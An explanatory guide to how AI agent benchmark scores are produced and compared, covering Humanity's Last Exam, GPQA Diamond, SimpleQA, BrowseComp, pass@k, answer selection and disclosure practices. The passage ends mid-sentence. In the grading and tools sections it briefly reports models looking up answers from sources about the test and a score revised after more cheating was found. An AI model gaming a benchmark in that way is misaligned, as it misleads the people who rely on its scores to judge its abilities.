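# How to read the benchmark scores of AI agents

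## What a benchmark score of an AI agent measures

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it search the web, execute code and act over many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage that the agent gets right. AI companies publish these scores with each new release. A score depends on the tools the agent can use as well as on the model, although readers tend to take it as a grade for the model alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered to a limited group of partners in April 2026, reports results on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. The model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them.

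Both scores come from the same neural network. Only the setup around it changed, and the scores differ by roughly 200 questions. The model therefore has two correct HLE scores, and a different token limit or grader could have produced a third.

An agent benchmark tests an **agent system**, which is a model together with its scaffold and tools. The **model** is the trained neural network that turns input text or images into output. The **scaffold** is the software around the model that supplies the prompts, tools, memory and retries, and determines when to stop. Many sources call the scaffold a "harness", but that word also refers to the software that gives the agent the benchmark's questions and records the scores. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, states that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and scaffold together.

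A **configuration** is everything the tester fixes for one run: the model version, scaffold, tools, effort level (how much the model reasons before it answers), number of attempts, question set and grader. A **no-tools score** comes from a configuration without web search, code execution or any other external tool. Such a run still needs a little software to send the model the questions and collect its replies.

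### From one question to a percentage

One of HLE's published sample questions is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The test's makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), include it in their paper describing HLE, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Getting from that question to a published percentage takes six steps, each involving a choice.

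The tester decides which set of questions the testing software draws from, which may be only part of the benchmark. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes software for running many benchmarks as agent tasks, includes an HLE run on 249 questions, about a tenth of each subject category. DeepSeek R1 cannot process images, so its HLE score covers only the text-only questions. According to *why benchmarking is hard*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding test SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble.

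**Building the prompt.** The scaffold wraps the question in instructions. HLE's own instructions are to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Other testers write their own wording, even for simple tests. Epoch AI found four different templates in four public implementations of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark. Their default "temperature", which controls how random the model's output is, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance on 198 questions. Wording probably matters little when a current reasoning model answers a short question, but Epoch warns that it can matter a lot in longer agent tasks.

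**Acting.** Without tools, the model reasons in text and then answers, so it must recall or infer the hummingbird's anatomy. With tools, it can write a request, such as a search query. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's working text, and the model then makes another request or answers. For its with-tools run, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview web search, page fetching, code execution and a way to call tools from inside a program. The scaffold also compacted the working text every 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which let a single attempt run to 3 million tokens. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss HLE.

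Evaluators also choose at this step whose servers run the model, though this choice is less visible. When Epoch AI sent the same open models to different hosting companies, some hosts returned errors or cut answers short. Epoch counted errors as failures in that experiment, so the same model scored differently on different hosts.

A benchmark's scorer has to extract the final answer from a reply that may be a page long. Multiple-choice tests often use a simple text pattern to find the letter. In the GPQA setup that *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* describes, the scorer reads the letter from a particular file, so an agent that works out the right choice but doesn't write the file gets no credit. HLE uses a second language model to copy out the final answer or record that there is none.

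**Grading.** On HLE, a second model grades the answers, and three testers each used a different one. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI used OpenAI's o3-mini and told it to compare each answer with the reference, allow a small margin on numerical problems and not try to solve the question itself. Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.6, and the Harbor run used GPT-5. Anthropic also had Opus 4.6 read every transcript of the run with tools. If the company confirmed that the model had taken an answer from a source about HLE, it counted the attempt as wrong even if the answer was right.

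**Averaging.** The last step turns the marks into a percentage. Most reported scores are **pass@1**, the average chance that a single attempt at a question is correct. If a tester makes *n* attempts at each of *N* questions, and *cᵢ* of the attempts at question *i* succeed, then

pass@1 = (1/*N*) × Σ (*cᵢ*/*n*).

Suppose an agent tries three questions five times each and succeeds five times on the first, three times on the second and never on the third. Its pass@1 is the average of the three success rates, (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3, or about 53%. Anthropic averaged its results over five trials in this way. Repeating trials makes the score less noisy, but the average doesn't show how the successes are spread across questions. An agent that always solves the same half of the questions and an agent that solves every question half the time both score 50%, though a user would soon notice the difference.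 The UK government's AI Security Institute writes in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that the average pass rates it usually reports are useful but leave out detail when presented alone.

No settled standard governs these choices, so two laboratories can follow a benchmark's published rules in good faith and still run different tests under the same name. NIST, the US standards agency, released draft guidance for comment in January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

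### Four tests of knowledge and reasoning

**GPQA Diamond** consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Experts wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a quick web search, and the Diamond subset holds those that specialists tend to get right and most other people get wrong. The human scores usually given for comparison are about 65% for experts in the field and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. The expert figure varies even within one source. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* page, part of an open collection of ready-to-run tests, gives 65% in its description and 69.7% as the expert baseline beside its Diamond results. Current models score far higher. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a ranking by an independent tester, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in both first place, with 96.3%, and second place, with 96.1%, because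 it treats each effort level as a separate entry.

**Humanity's Last Exam** was released in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the preprint that introduced it, gives the motive that models had passed 90% on the popular tests of the day. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions, with a $500,000 prize pool as an incentive. About 41% of the questions are mathematics. Roughly a quarter are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest require an exact answer. About 14% require the model to read an image as well as text.

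How the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI selected the questions affects what an HLE score means. Before a contributor could submit a question, software tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which were leading models at the time, and on two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model answered correctly, since a model might guess. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees then refined these, and the organizers and expert reviewers approved the final set of 2,500, with a further private set held back.

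After HLE's release, the organizers also looked for questions whose answers were too easy to find online. They flagged any question that a model answered correctly with search and incorrectly without it, checked those by hand, and removed the ones that a web search easily answered. Because the organizers tried to remove the most obvious benefit of a search tool, the gap between Claude Mythos Preview's two scores is more interesting than it would be on an ordinary quiz.

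At launch, scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.5% for DeepSeek R1. They were low partly by design, because the filter had already removed most questions such models could answer.

**SimpleQA** tests recall of short facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built the benchmark's 4,326 questions. A paid annotator wrote a question with one answer that would not change over time, then looked at four replies to it from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If none of the four was wrong, the annotator had to write a different question. A second annotator then answered the question independently, and OpenAI kept it only if the two annotators agreed.

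SimpleQA grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model can gain by declining to answer. The same set of replies can therefore produce several scores. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and declined 1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35%. GPT-4o leads by more than nine points on plain accuracy. Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, which combines the share correct among all questions (*a*) with the share correct among attempted questions (*b*) as 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). The F-scores are closer, at 38.4 for GPT-4o and 35.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

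What SimpleQA measures depends on whether the model has tools. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the further training of existing models, uses a revised version, SimpleQA Verified, to test what a model has stored in its parameters, with no tools or supporting text. If the same model has a search engine, the benchmark tests its ability to look things up.

**BrowseComp** tests how well an agent can look things up. It has 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but very hard to find. *LakeQA* (2026) reports that the question writers started with a fact and added conditions until only that fact met them all. An invented example on Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp* page asks for a 1995 film starring an actress who married a certain World Cup goalscorer two years after his team won. The writers had to confirm that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that the best AI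 systems of the time failed to find it. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writers made the question harder.

People do poorly on BrowseComp. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which introduces a newer test in the same style, reports that annotators solved about 30% of BrowseComp questions using web search alone, though they had to try for at least two hours before giving up. GPT-4o with browsing scored 1.9% in the original evaluation. Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search, code execution and a budget of 3 million tokens.

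The same questions can test either a model or an agent system, depending on how they are run. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* packages GPQA Diamond, HLE and SimpleQA as agent tasks, although all three can also run as plain question and answer. BrowseComp can run without browsing, which is off by default in the Inspect Evals version.

### Model, product or progress of the field

Many readers take a score like 64.7% as a property of the model, showing that it knows more or reasons better than another. Anthropic invites this comparison by printing Claude Mythos Preview's results beside those of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the competitors' figures taken from their developers' reports or from public leaderboards. Claude Mythos Preview comes first on HLE with and without tools, but the order below it depends on whether the models have tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro is ahead of GPT-5.4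 without tools, 44.4% to 39.8%, and slightly behind it with them, 51.4% to 52.1%. "Humanity's Last Exam", the paper that introduced HLE, says that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself suggest that a system can do research on its own.

A buyer is more likely to want to know how the product performs with the tools and restrictions that customers get. Two products built on the same model can score differently. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while Mythos is available only to vetted organizations. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened.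 Epoch AI recommends testing every model with the same standard scaffold to compare models, and testing leading commercial products such as Claude Code to find out how much the best systems can do.

Policymakers and forecasters often care more about the field's progress than about any single system. HLE's makers wanted the test to give both groups a common reference point. Epoch AI merges 59 tests, listed in *Included benchmarks*, into one index that scores 264 models. Scores on HLE alone rose from at most 8.5% at launch to 25.3% for GPT-5 later in 2025 and 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. But the launch models answered a standard prompt, while Fable 5.2 had tools, so the rise from 8.5% to 74.2% reflects both better models and the use of tools.

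## Finding out what was run and how many attempts it had

To tell how much of the rise in HLE scores comes from better models and how much from added tools, a reader has to find out what each tester ran. Companies seldom publish the whole configuration in one place. A launch post usually has a table of scores with short row labels such as "with tools", and a few more settings in the footnotes. The system card, a longer technical document released with the model, often has a section for each benchmark. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, is more than 200 pages long. It includes a section on HLE and an appendix listing the websites that Anthropic blocked during the test.

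Leaderboards need a different check, because some operators run the tests themselves and others copy scores. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself. The video-call company Zoom compiles its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* from scores that developers announce, and it includes a system of its own in the ranking.

A practical order is to read the row label first, then the footnotes, then the benchmark's section in the system card. If the table includes a competitor's score, it helps to find out where the company got it and repeat the search in that source. A second tester's result for the same model is a useful final check.

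The reader is looking for eight items: the question set, the tools, the effort level, the limits on tokens, time and steps, the number of attempts, the rule for choosing a final answer, the grader, and who ran the test. Attempts and answer selection involve some mathematics, so they come after the other six.

### How the settings move a score

Of HLE's 2,500 questions, 2,158 are text-only. Scores are usually a little higher on the text-only set. Zoom AI lists Kimi K2.6 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 54.0% on the full set and 55.5% on the text-only questions. Zoom AI's own system scores 53.0% and 55.2%. A third set with a similar name, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions and is part of Artificial Analysis's current index.

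The label "with tools" covers search tools of very different quality. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, compared search providers while keeping the model and effort level fixed. With one turn, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 33.7% using Perplexity's search and 23.7% using Parallel's. A search tool may also contain another language model. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) gave the open model GLM-4.5 a tool in which a second model read web pages and passed on the relevant parts. The agent scored 12% on BrowseComp when GPT-4o-mini did the reading and 19% when the stronger K2 did.

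More reasoning effort usually raises the score, the cost and the waiting time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 flagship, states in a note under the tables that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Reporting the maximum is a reasonable way to show what a model can do, but it favors lucky runs. Even if five effort levels were equally good, the best of five noisy scores would be higher than their average. The maximum may also come from a setting that few customers use. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page labels the tested configuration "Max" and lists the model's default effort as medium.

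Tight limits lower scores, sometimes for reasons largely unrelated to ability. OpenAI reports 5.5% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of exploiting recent browser flaws, and attributes this to the benchmark's 300-turn limit. The model reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Zeng and colleagues found a comparable effect on BrowseComp, where GLM-4.5 tended to stop searching early. When they gave it more searches and told it to continue, its score rose from 19% to 27%, but pushing models further in this way eventually made them perform worse.

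Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a single grader could be too strict or too lenient. For *LoHoSearch*, a newer and harder test in the style of BrowseComp, they therefore graded every answer twice, with two models and two sets of instructions, and averaged the results. Grading rules also have to cover questions that the model refuses to answer. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards intervened, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 could answer in its place. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, and that Artificial Analysis counted Opus's answers. Vals AI, another independent tester, published one set of scores that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure.

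It matters who ran the test, because a developer has an incentive to look for the settings that suit its own model. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, a newsletter article about one week of model releases, describes how a new model may get a fresh run with the latest scaffold and the highest effort, while its competitors appear with older or third-party scores. This tends to widen the new model's lead even if every number in the table is accurate.

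### Four scores for Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, along with Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on a question in parallel. Four HLE scores circulated for the release.

| Score | System | Tools | Question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.4% | Grok 4 | None | Probably all 2,500 |
| 38.6% | Grok 4 | Python and internet | All 2,500 |
| 44.4% | Grok 4 Heavy | Python and internet | All 2,500 |
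| 50.7% | Grok 4 Heavy | Python and internet | 2,158 text-only |

The question sets for the last three are well documented. Zoom AI lists 38.6% and 44.4% under the full set and 50.7% under the text-only set. xAI also labels the 50.7% "text-only subset" in its *Grok 4* (2025) announcement. Earlier in the same post, however, xAI writes that Heavy is the first model to score 50% on HLE and doesn't mention a subset. Heavy scored 44.4% on the full set.

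Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives the 25.4% score together with 38.6% and 44.4%, and describes HLE as a 2,500-question benchmark, so all three scores probably cover the full set.

If so, adding tools raised Grok 4's score by 13.2 points, and moving to the multi-agent version added another 5.8. Dropping the image questions then raised the headline score by 6.3 points, slightly more than the extra agents did, without any change to the system.

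That last gap is unusually large, apparently because Heavy did very poorly on questions with images. A score of 44.4% on 2,500 questions means about 1,110 correct answers, and 50.7% on 2,158 means about 1,094. If Heavy ran with the same settings both times, it answered only about 16 of the 342 image questions correctly, or 5%. The same calculation gives about 45% for Kimi K2.6 Thinking. Readers couldn't learn of Heavy's apparent weakness from the 50.7% score, which leaves out the image questions.

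Settings also get lost when other people repeat a score. The caption on xAI's chart gives the setting for Heavy's 44.4% as "with Python and Internet tools". The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI’s new AI model* reports this correctly, but *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* has the score as without tools.

*Grok 4 Various Things*, a commentary on the release, points out that Artificial Analysis measured only 24% on HLE, while xAI advertised 44%. Artificial Analysis runs its current HLE-Diamond test without tools. If it also ran HLE without tools in 2025, its score should be compared with xAI's no-tools score of 25.4%, which is nearly the same.

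### Repeated attempts

A tester who runs each question several times can report more than pass@1. **Pass@k** is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, and **pass^k** is the chance that all *k* are correct. Suppose a single attempt at some question succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. For that question,

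pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

The benchmark score is the average of these values over all questions.

Take a benchmark on which an agent always solves half of the questions (*p* = 1) and solves each of the others 40% of the time (*p* = 0.4). With four attempts at each question, the three scores are:

pass@1 = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 70%

pass@4 = ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 94%

pass^4 = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 51%

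An agent system could truthfully be advertised as scoring 94%, 70% or 51%. The 94% is how often at least one of four attempts produces a right answer. The 51% is closer to what a user needs to know if they will run the agent repeatedly and can't tolerate a mistake.

Pass@1 alone is not enough to calculate pass@4 or pass^4, because it doesn't show how the successes are spread across questions. A second agent with a 70% chance on every question would have the same pass@1, but its pass@4 would be 99% and its pass^4 would be 24%.

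OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a cybersecurity test of working out what a program does without its source code, show how extra attempts help less when the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. The much smaller gain implies that there are some tasks Sol almost never solves. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so it could solve nearly all of the tasks it failed the first time when given more attempts. The same reasoning applies to HLE or any other benchmark with repeated attempts.

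In practice the tester doesn't know *p* and has to estimate the scores from a limited number of attempts. If *c* of *n* attempts at a question succeed, pass@k is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*. With three successes in five attempts, there are ten possible pairs. Nine contain at least one success and three contain only successes, so the estimates are 90% for pass@2 and 30% for pass^2.

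Pass@k has a practical weakness on tests of knowledge, because someone who uses the agent has to pick out the correct answer from the *k* candidates. During a benchmark run, the candidates are checked against an answer key. A programmer can often do something similar by running tests on each version of the code. A person who asks an HLE-style question because they don't know the answer has nothing like an answer key to check the candidates against.

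### Choosing one answer from many

A system that makes several attempts but submits only one answer needs a rule for choosing it. Majority voting takes the most common answer. Weighted voting gives more weight to answers with higher confidence ratings, and best-of-N takes the answer with the highest rating. The rating may come from the model that produced the answer or from a separate judge, which many papers call a verifier.

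Voting helps only if the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on choosing among the parallel attempts of search agents, gives the example of an agent that gives the correct answer 20% of the time, one wrong answer 50% of the time and another wrong answer 30% of the time. As the number of attempts grows, pass@k approaches 100% because at least one attempt is almost certain to be correct, but the accuracy of majority voting approaches zero because the most common answer is wrong.

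The agent above that scored 70% is right 40% of the time on the harder half of the questions. Majority voting over many attempts lowers its total score to 50% if its wrong attempts at each of those questions all give the same answer, and raises it to almost 100% if they are scattered over many different answers.

BrowseComp is well suited to selecting among several answers because its answers are easier to check than to find. On 100 randomly chosen questions, Zeng and colleagues found that GLM-4.5 made an average of about 75 tool calls to find an answer and about 18 to check one. Their verifier was the same kind of search agent with different instructions. It looked up whether a proposed answer met the conditions in the question, then rated its confidence in that answer.

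With one attempt, GLM-4.5 got 16% of the questions right. With 32 attempts, the right answer appeared at least once for 67% of them, but majority voting over the same number of attempts scored only 40.8%. A vote over eight attempts scored 35.7% without the verifier and 45% with it. Adding the verifier took about 100 more tool calls, whereas going from eight votes to 32 took about 560 more. With only 100 questions, the difference between 40.8% and 45% could be due to chance. The gap between 40.8% and 67% is too large for that, and it consists of questions that the agent answered correctly at least once but the vote got wrong.

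Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on LoHoSearch, using the selection rules associated with BrowseComp. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 9.3% with one attempt and 38.3% on pass@16. The best rule, taking the answer in which the model expressed the most confidence, reached 24.6%. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) extends the comparison to coding and tool-use tasks with up to 16 attempts. Voting, selection by the model itself and selection by GPT-5 as an outside judge all fell short of pass@k. Choosing the right answer seems to be a separate problem that extra attempts don't solve.

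A score obtained by voting or by a judge is still a fair measure of a product, since the system picks its answer without access to the answer key. But it measures a larger system than the model's name suggests. Zeng and colleagues raised the score of Tongyi DeepResearch, a search model from Alibaba, from 43% to 69% on BrowseComp by using 16 attempts and a verifier. Tongyi DeepResearch was a poor verifier, so they used GLM-4.5 instead. The 69% therefore depends on two models, although only one is in the published name.

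A score labeled "pass@1" may still involve several attempts behind the scenes. xAI uses the label on a chart of text-only HLE results that includes extra computation at the time of answering. Grok 4 Heavy runs multiple agents but gives one answer, so from the outside it makes one attempt. Multi-agent scores from other companies need the same care. R&D World (2026), a trade publication, lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 93.3% as a multi-agent system, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3% and 88.5%, respectively.

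Zoom AI's list allows a rough estimate for HLE. It includes several models in both an ordinary version and a more expensive one with a name such as "Pro", "Heavy" or "Contemplating". GPT-5.5 scores 52.2% and GPT-5.5 Pro 57.2%, while Meta's Muse Spark scores 50.4% in its ordinary version and 58.4% in its Contemplating version. Across eight such pairs, the more expensive version scores 4.5 to 8 points higher. Developers build these versions in different ways, so the gains can't be credited to parallel attempts alone, but they show that versions whose names differ by one word can have substantially different scores.

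### What testers disclose

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that scores on long agent tasks can't support comparisons between models unless the testers describe the scaffold. They accept two designs for such comparisons. Testers can run every model in the same scaffold, or they can try several models in several scaffolds and report how much each contributes. In either case they want a "Harness Card" with every score, covering seven layers:

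| Layer | Main points to disclose |
|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, time limits, maximum number of steps |
| Tool | List of tools, how the scaffold describes them to the model, format of error messages |
| Context | Limit on working text, rules for summarizing and retrieving earlier steps, lasting memory |
| Scheduling | The agent's basic loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation to other agents |
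| Observability | Logs and traces, and whether anyone can audit failures afterwards |
| Verification | How the scaffold reads the output, self-checks, tests, detection of anomalies |
| Governance | Permissions, lists of allowed and forbidden actions, points where a human must approve |

Most of the evidence comes from coding tests, where changing only the scaffold moved scores by many points. The argument is limited to tasks with many steps of tool use and recovery from errors, and to models of similar ability. BrowseComp fits that description, as does HLE with tools when the agent searches a lot, but a no-tools run of GPQA Diamond does not.

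For a test like HLE, the card has no field for the question set, the effort level, the number of independent runs or the model that grades written answers. A tester could fill in all seven layers and still leave a reader unsure whether a score covers 2,500 questions or 2,158. Zhang and colleagues report most of these details for their own experiment, which used 100 coding problems, two runs of each combination and the model providers' default settings.

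Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page covers those points well. For each test in its index, a table gives the number of questions, the number of repeats, the type of answer, the scoring method, whether the model has tools and whether the test is private. The HLE-Diamond entry shows 1,000 questions, one run, open answers, no tools and a language model that checks each answer against the key. The page also has sections for the prompts, the patterns that extract answers, the graders' instructions and the version history. This is most of what a reader needs for HLE-Diamond, because it involves no tools. For tests with tools, the table only shows a tick, while the Harness Card calls for a full list.

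A score also depends on the version of the benchmark. OpenAI's launch page lists GPT-6 Astra at 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's index, but Artificial Analysis's page for the model now lists 57. The index has since moved to version 5.0, which has a different set of tests, and the model probably hasn't changed.

The launch tables of early September 2026 are harder to use. Within a week, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Marie compared their scores on DeepSWE, a coding test: 75.4% for Muse Spark, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Gemini and 67.4% for Fable 5.1. These scores come from separate launches with partly undisclosed and sometimes different settings, so they don't form a reliable ranking. Google and Meta each ran their own models and took their competitors' DeepSWE scores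 from a public leaderboard. Both state this in their published methods, so a reader can at least trace the numbers.

Tracing the HLE scores in OpenAI's table takes more guesswork. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% with tools, Fable 5.1 at 65.0%, Fable 5 at 63.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 63.6%. The row has no footnote giving the source of the Claude scores. Marie noticed that all three match Anthropic's own table exactly, which is good evidence that OpenAI copied them. Anthropic also copies most of its competitors' scores, but it discloses this in general terms in its system card, where it adds that it ran some of the tests itself.

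Copying a published score is reasonable if the source is clear and the configuration matches. When configurations differ, the same model can appear with several scores in the same week. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, in Anthropic's and Google's tables, 70.2% in OpenAI's and 68.3% in Meta's. OpenAI explains part of the difference in a footnote, which says that its table uses the official settings and a subset of tasks that work offline, whereas Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading.

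On AutomationBench, which tests office workflows, Opus 5 scores 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 19.6% and 46.7%. The two tables use different configurations. Opus 5 leads in both, but the scores in Meta's table are roughly twice as high and the lead is 3.6 points instead of 7.3. Someone who compared Opus 5's score from Meta's table with Sol's from Anthropic's would find a lead of more than 30 points.

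### When an item is missing

A score with an incomplete description still supports the limited claim that some configuration of the system got that percentage on some version of the test. Whether it supports a comparison depends on how much the missing detail could have changed the score. On HLE, an unstated question set might account for about two points, or six if the system is bad with images, and a multi-agent version might account for five to eight. An unexplained lead of three points on HLE is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. On BrowseComp, the number of attempts matters far more, since GLM-4.5 scored anywhere from 16% to 67% depending on how Zeng and colleagues counted its attempts.

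It also helps to know which way a reporting choice moves a score. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's best score at any effort level, which can only raise its results, so that choice can't explain why Astra is 7.8 points behind Fable 5.1 on HLE with tools. Differences in search tools, token limits or graders could still explain the gap. It is large enough to take seriously, but readers can't tell from OpenAI's table alone whether it comes from the models.

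Comparing one tester's results with each other is safer than comparing them with another company's, because the reader has to assume less. If xAI changed only the tools between its two runs of Grok 4, the 13.2-point gain is valid even though the token limit and the grader's instructions are unknown, because both were the same in each run. The reader still has to trust that xAI changed nothing else.

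A missing detail is poor evidence of misconduct. Zoom AI marks systems whose developers mention filtering out websites that discuss HLE, and warns that a missing mark means only that it found no such mention. The same caution applies to other settings, such as the number of attempts. If a launch post omits that number, the score may be an ordinary average of single attempts, but it shouldn't decide a close comparison until the developer confirms this.

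## How much tools add to a score

Grok 4 gained 13.2 points on HLE when xAI gave it Python and internet access. How much a model gains depends on both the tools and the questions, because search, code execution and context management each help with a different part of the work.

### What each tool replaces

A search tool lets a model look up obscure facts it didn't learn in training, but the model has to write a good query, choose the right page and read it correctly. Search helps most when the answer is on a web page, as with SimpleQA's questions about prizewinners. It helps less when the model has to derive the answer, though it may still turn up a useful formula or method.

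Without code execution, a model that multiplies long numbers or counts thousands of cases has to write out every step and can make a mistake at any of them. A short program gives the exact result. Much of HLE is mathematics, so code could help a lot there. But the model still has to work out how to approach a problem, and on some difficult mathematics tools add almost nothing. In July 2026 Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 5 on ArxivMath, a set of 49 problems from the abstracts of recent research papers. With four attempts at each problem, the model scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them, a difference of one correct attempt in 196. It also earned full marks without tools on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs.

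Context management lets an agent keep working after it fills its context window, the most text a model can take in at once. In one method, compaction, the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. This makes no difference on short questions, but a BrowseComp question may take dozens of tool calls. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on BrowseComp as the limit on total tokens rose from 1 million to 10 million. The model didn't reach the limit on most questions, so the improvement came from the very hard ones. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't benefit from a higher limit, which suggests that extra tokens only help a model that can keep making progress.

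### Calculating the gain

To measure what tools add, a tester runs the same model on the same questions twice, once with tools and once without, and keeps the effort level and grader the same. If *N* is the no-tools score and *T* is the score with tools, both in percent, then

gain in points = *T* − *N*

share of errors removed = (*T* − *N*) / (100 − *N*)

Without tools, Grok 4 scored 25.4% on HLE, so it got 74.6% of the questions wrong. With tools, it scored 38.6%, a gain of 13.2 points that reduced its error rate by about 18% (13.2/74.6). The same calculation gives a reduction of about 22% for Claude Opus 4.6, which went from 40.0% to 53.1%, and about 18% for Claude Mythos Preview, which went from 56.8% to 64.7%.

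Tools removed about the same share of errors for Grok 4 and Claude Mythos Preview. Grok 4 gained many more points because it made far more errors without tools. The gain in points is the better measure of how many more questions a system will answer correctly, while the share of errors removed is better for comparing the effect of tools on models that start from different levels.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
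|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.0% | 13.0 | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5% | 63.9% | 7.4 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |

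The table uses 53.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 because Anthropic lowered the original score after an improved check found three more cases of cheating. The last pair of scores comes from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which collects published scores and copied this pair from DeepSeek's model page.

Tools remove 16% to 22% of errors for all five Claude models, as they do for Grok 4 and GPT-5.4. A reader who knew only the no-tools score of one of these Claude models, and assumed that tools remove 18% of errors, would predict its score with tools to within about two points. The same method would put DeepSeek's model at 53%, seven points too low, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54%, three points too high, so 18% is a rough rule only for Anthropic's models on this test. LLM Reference notes that DeepSeek's page doesn't describe the tools, so the model may use tools unusually well or may have had better ones.

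A small revision to a score can also change how much tools appear to add. By September, Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.1 listed Claude Opus 5 at 63.6% with tools, down from 64.7%. If the no-tools score stayed the same, tools removed 17% of the errors rather than 19%.

The share is a net figure, because tools can also lead a model away from an answer it would have got right. Suppose tools fix a fraction *a* of the questions that the model gets wrong without them and spoil a fraction *b* of those it gets right. Then

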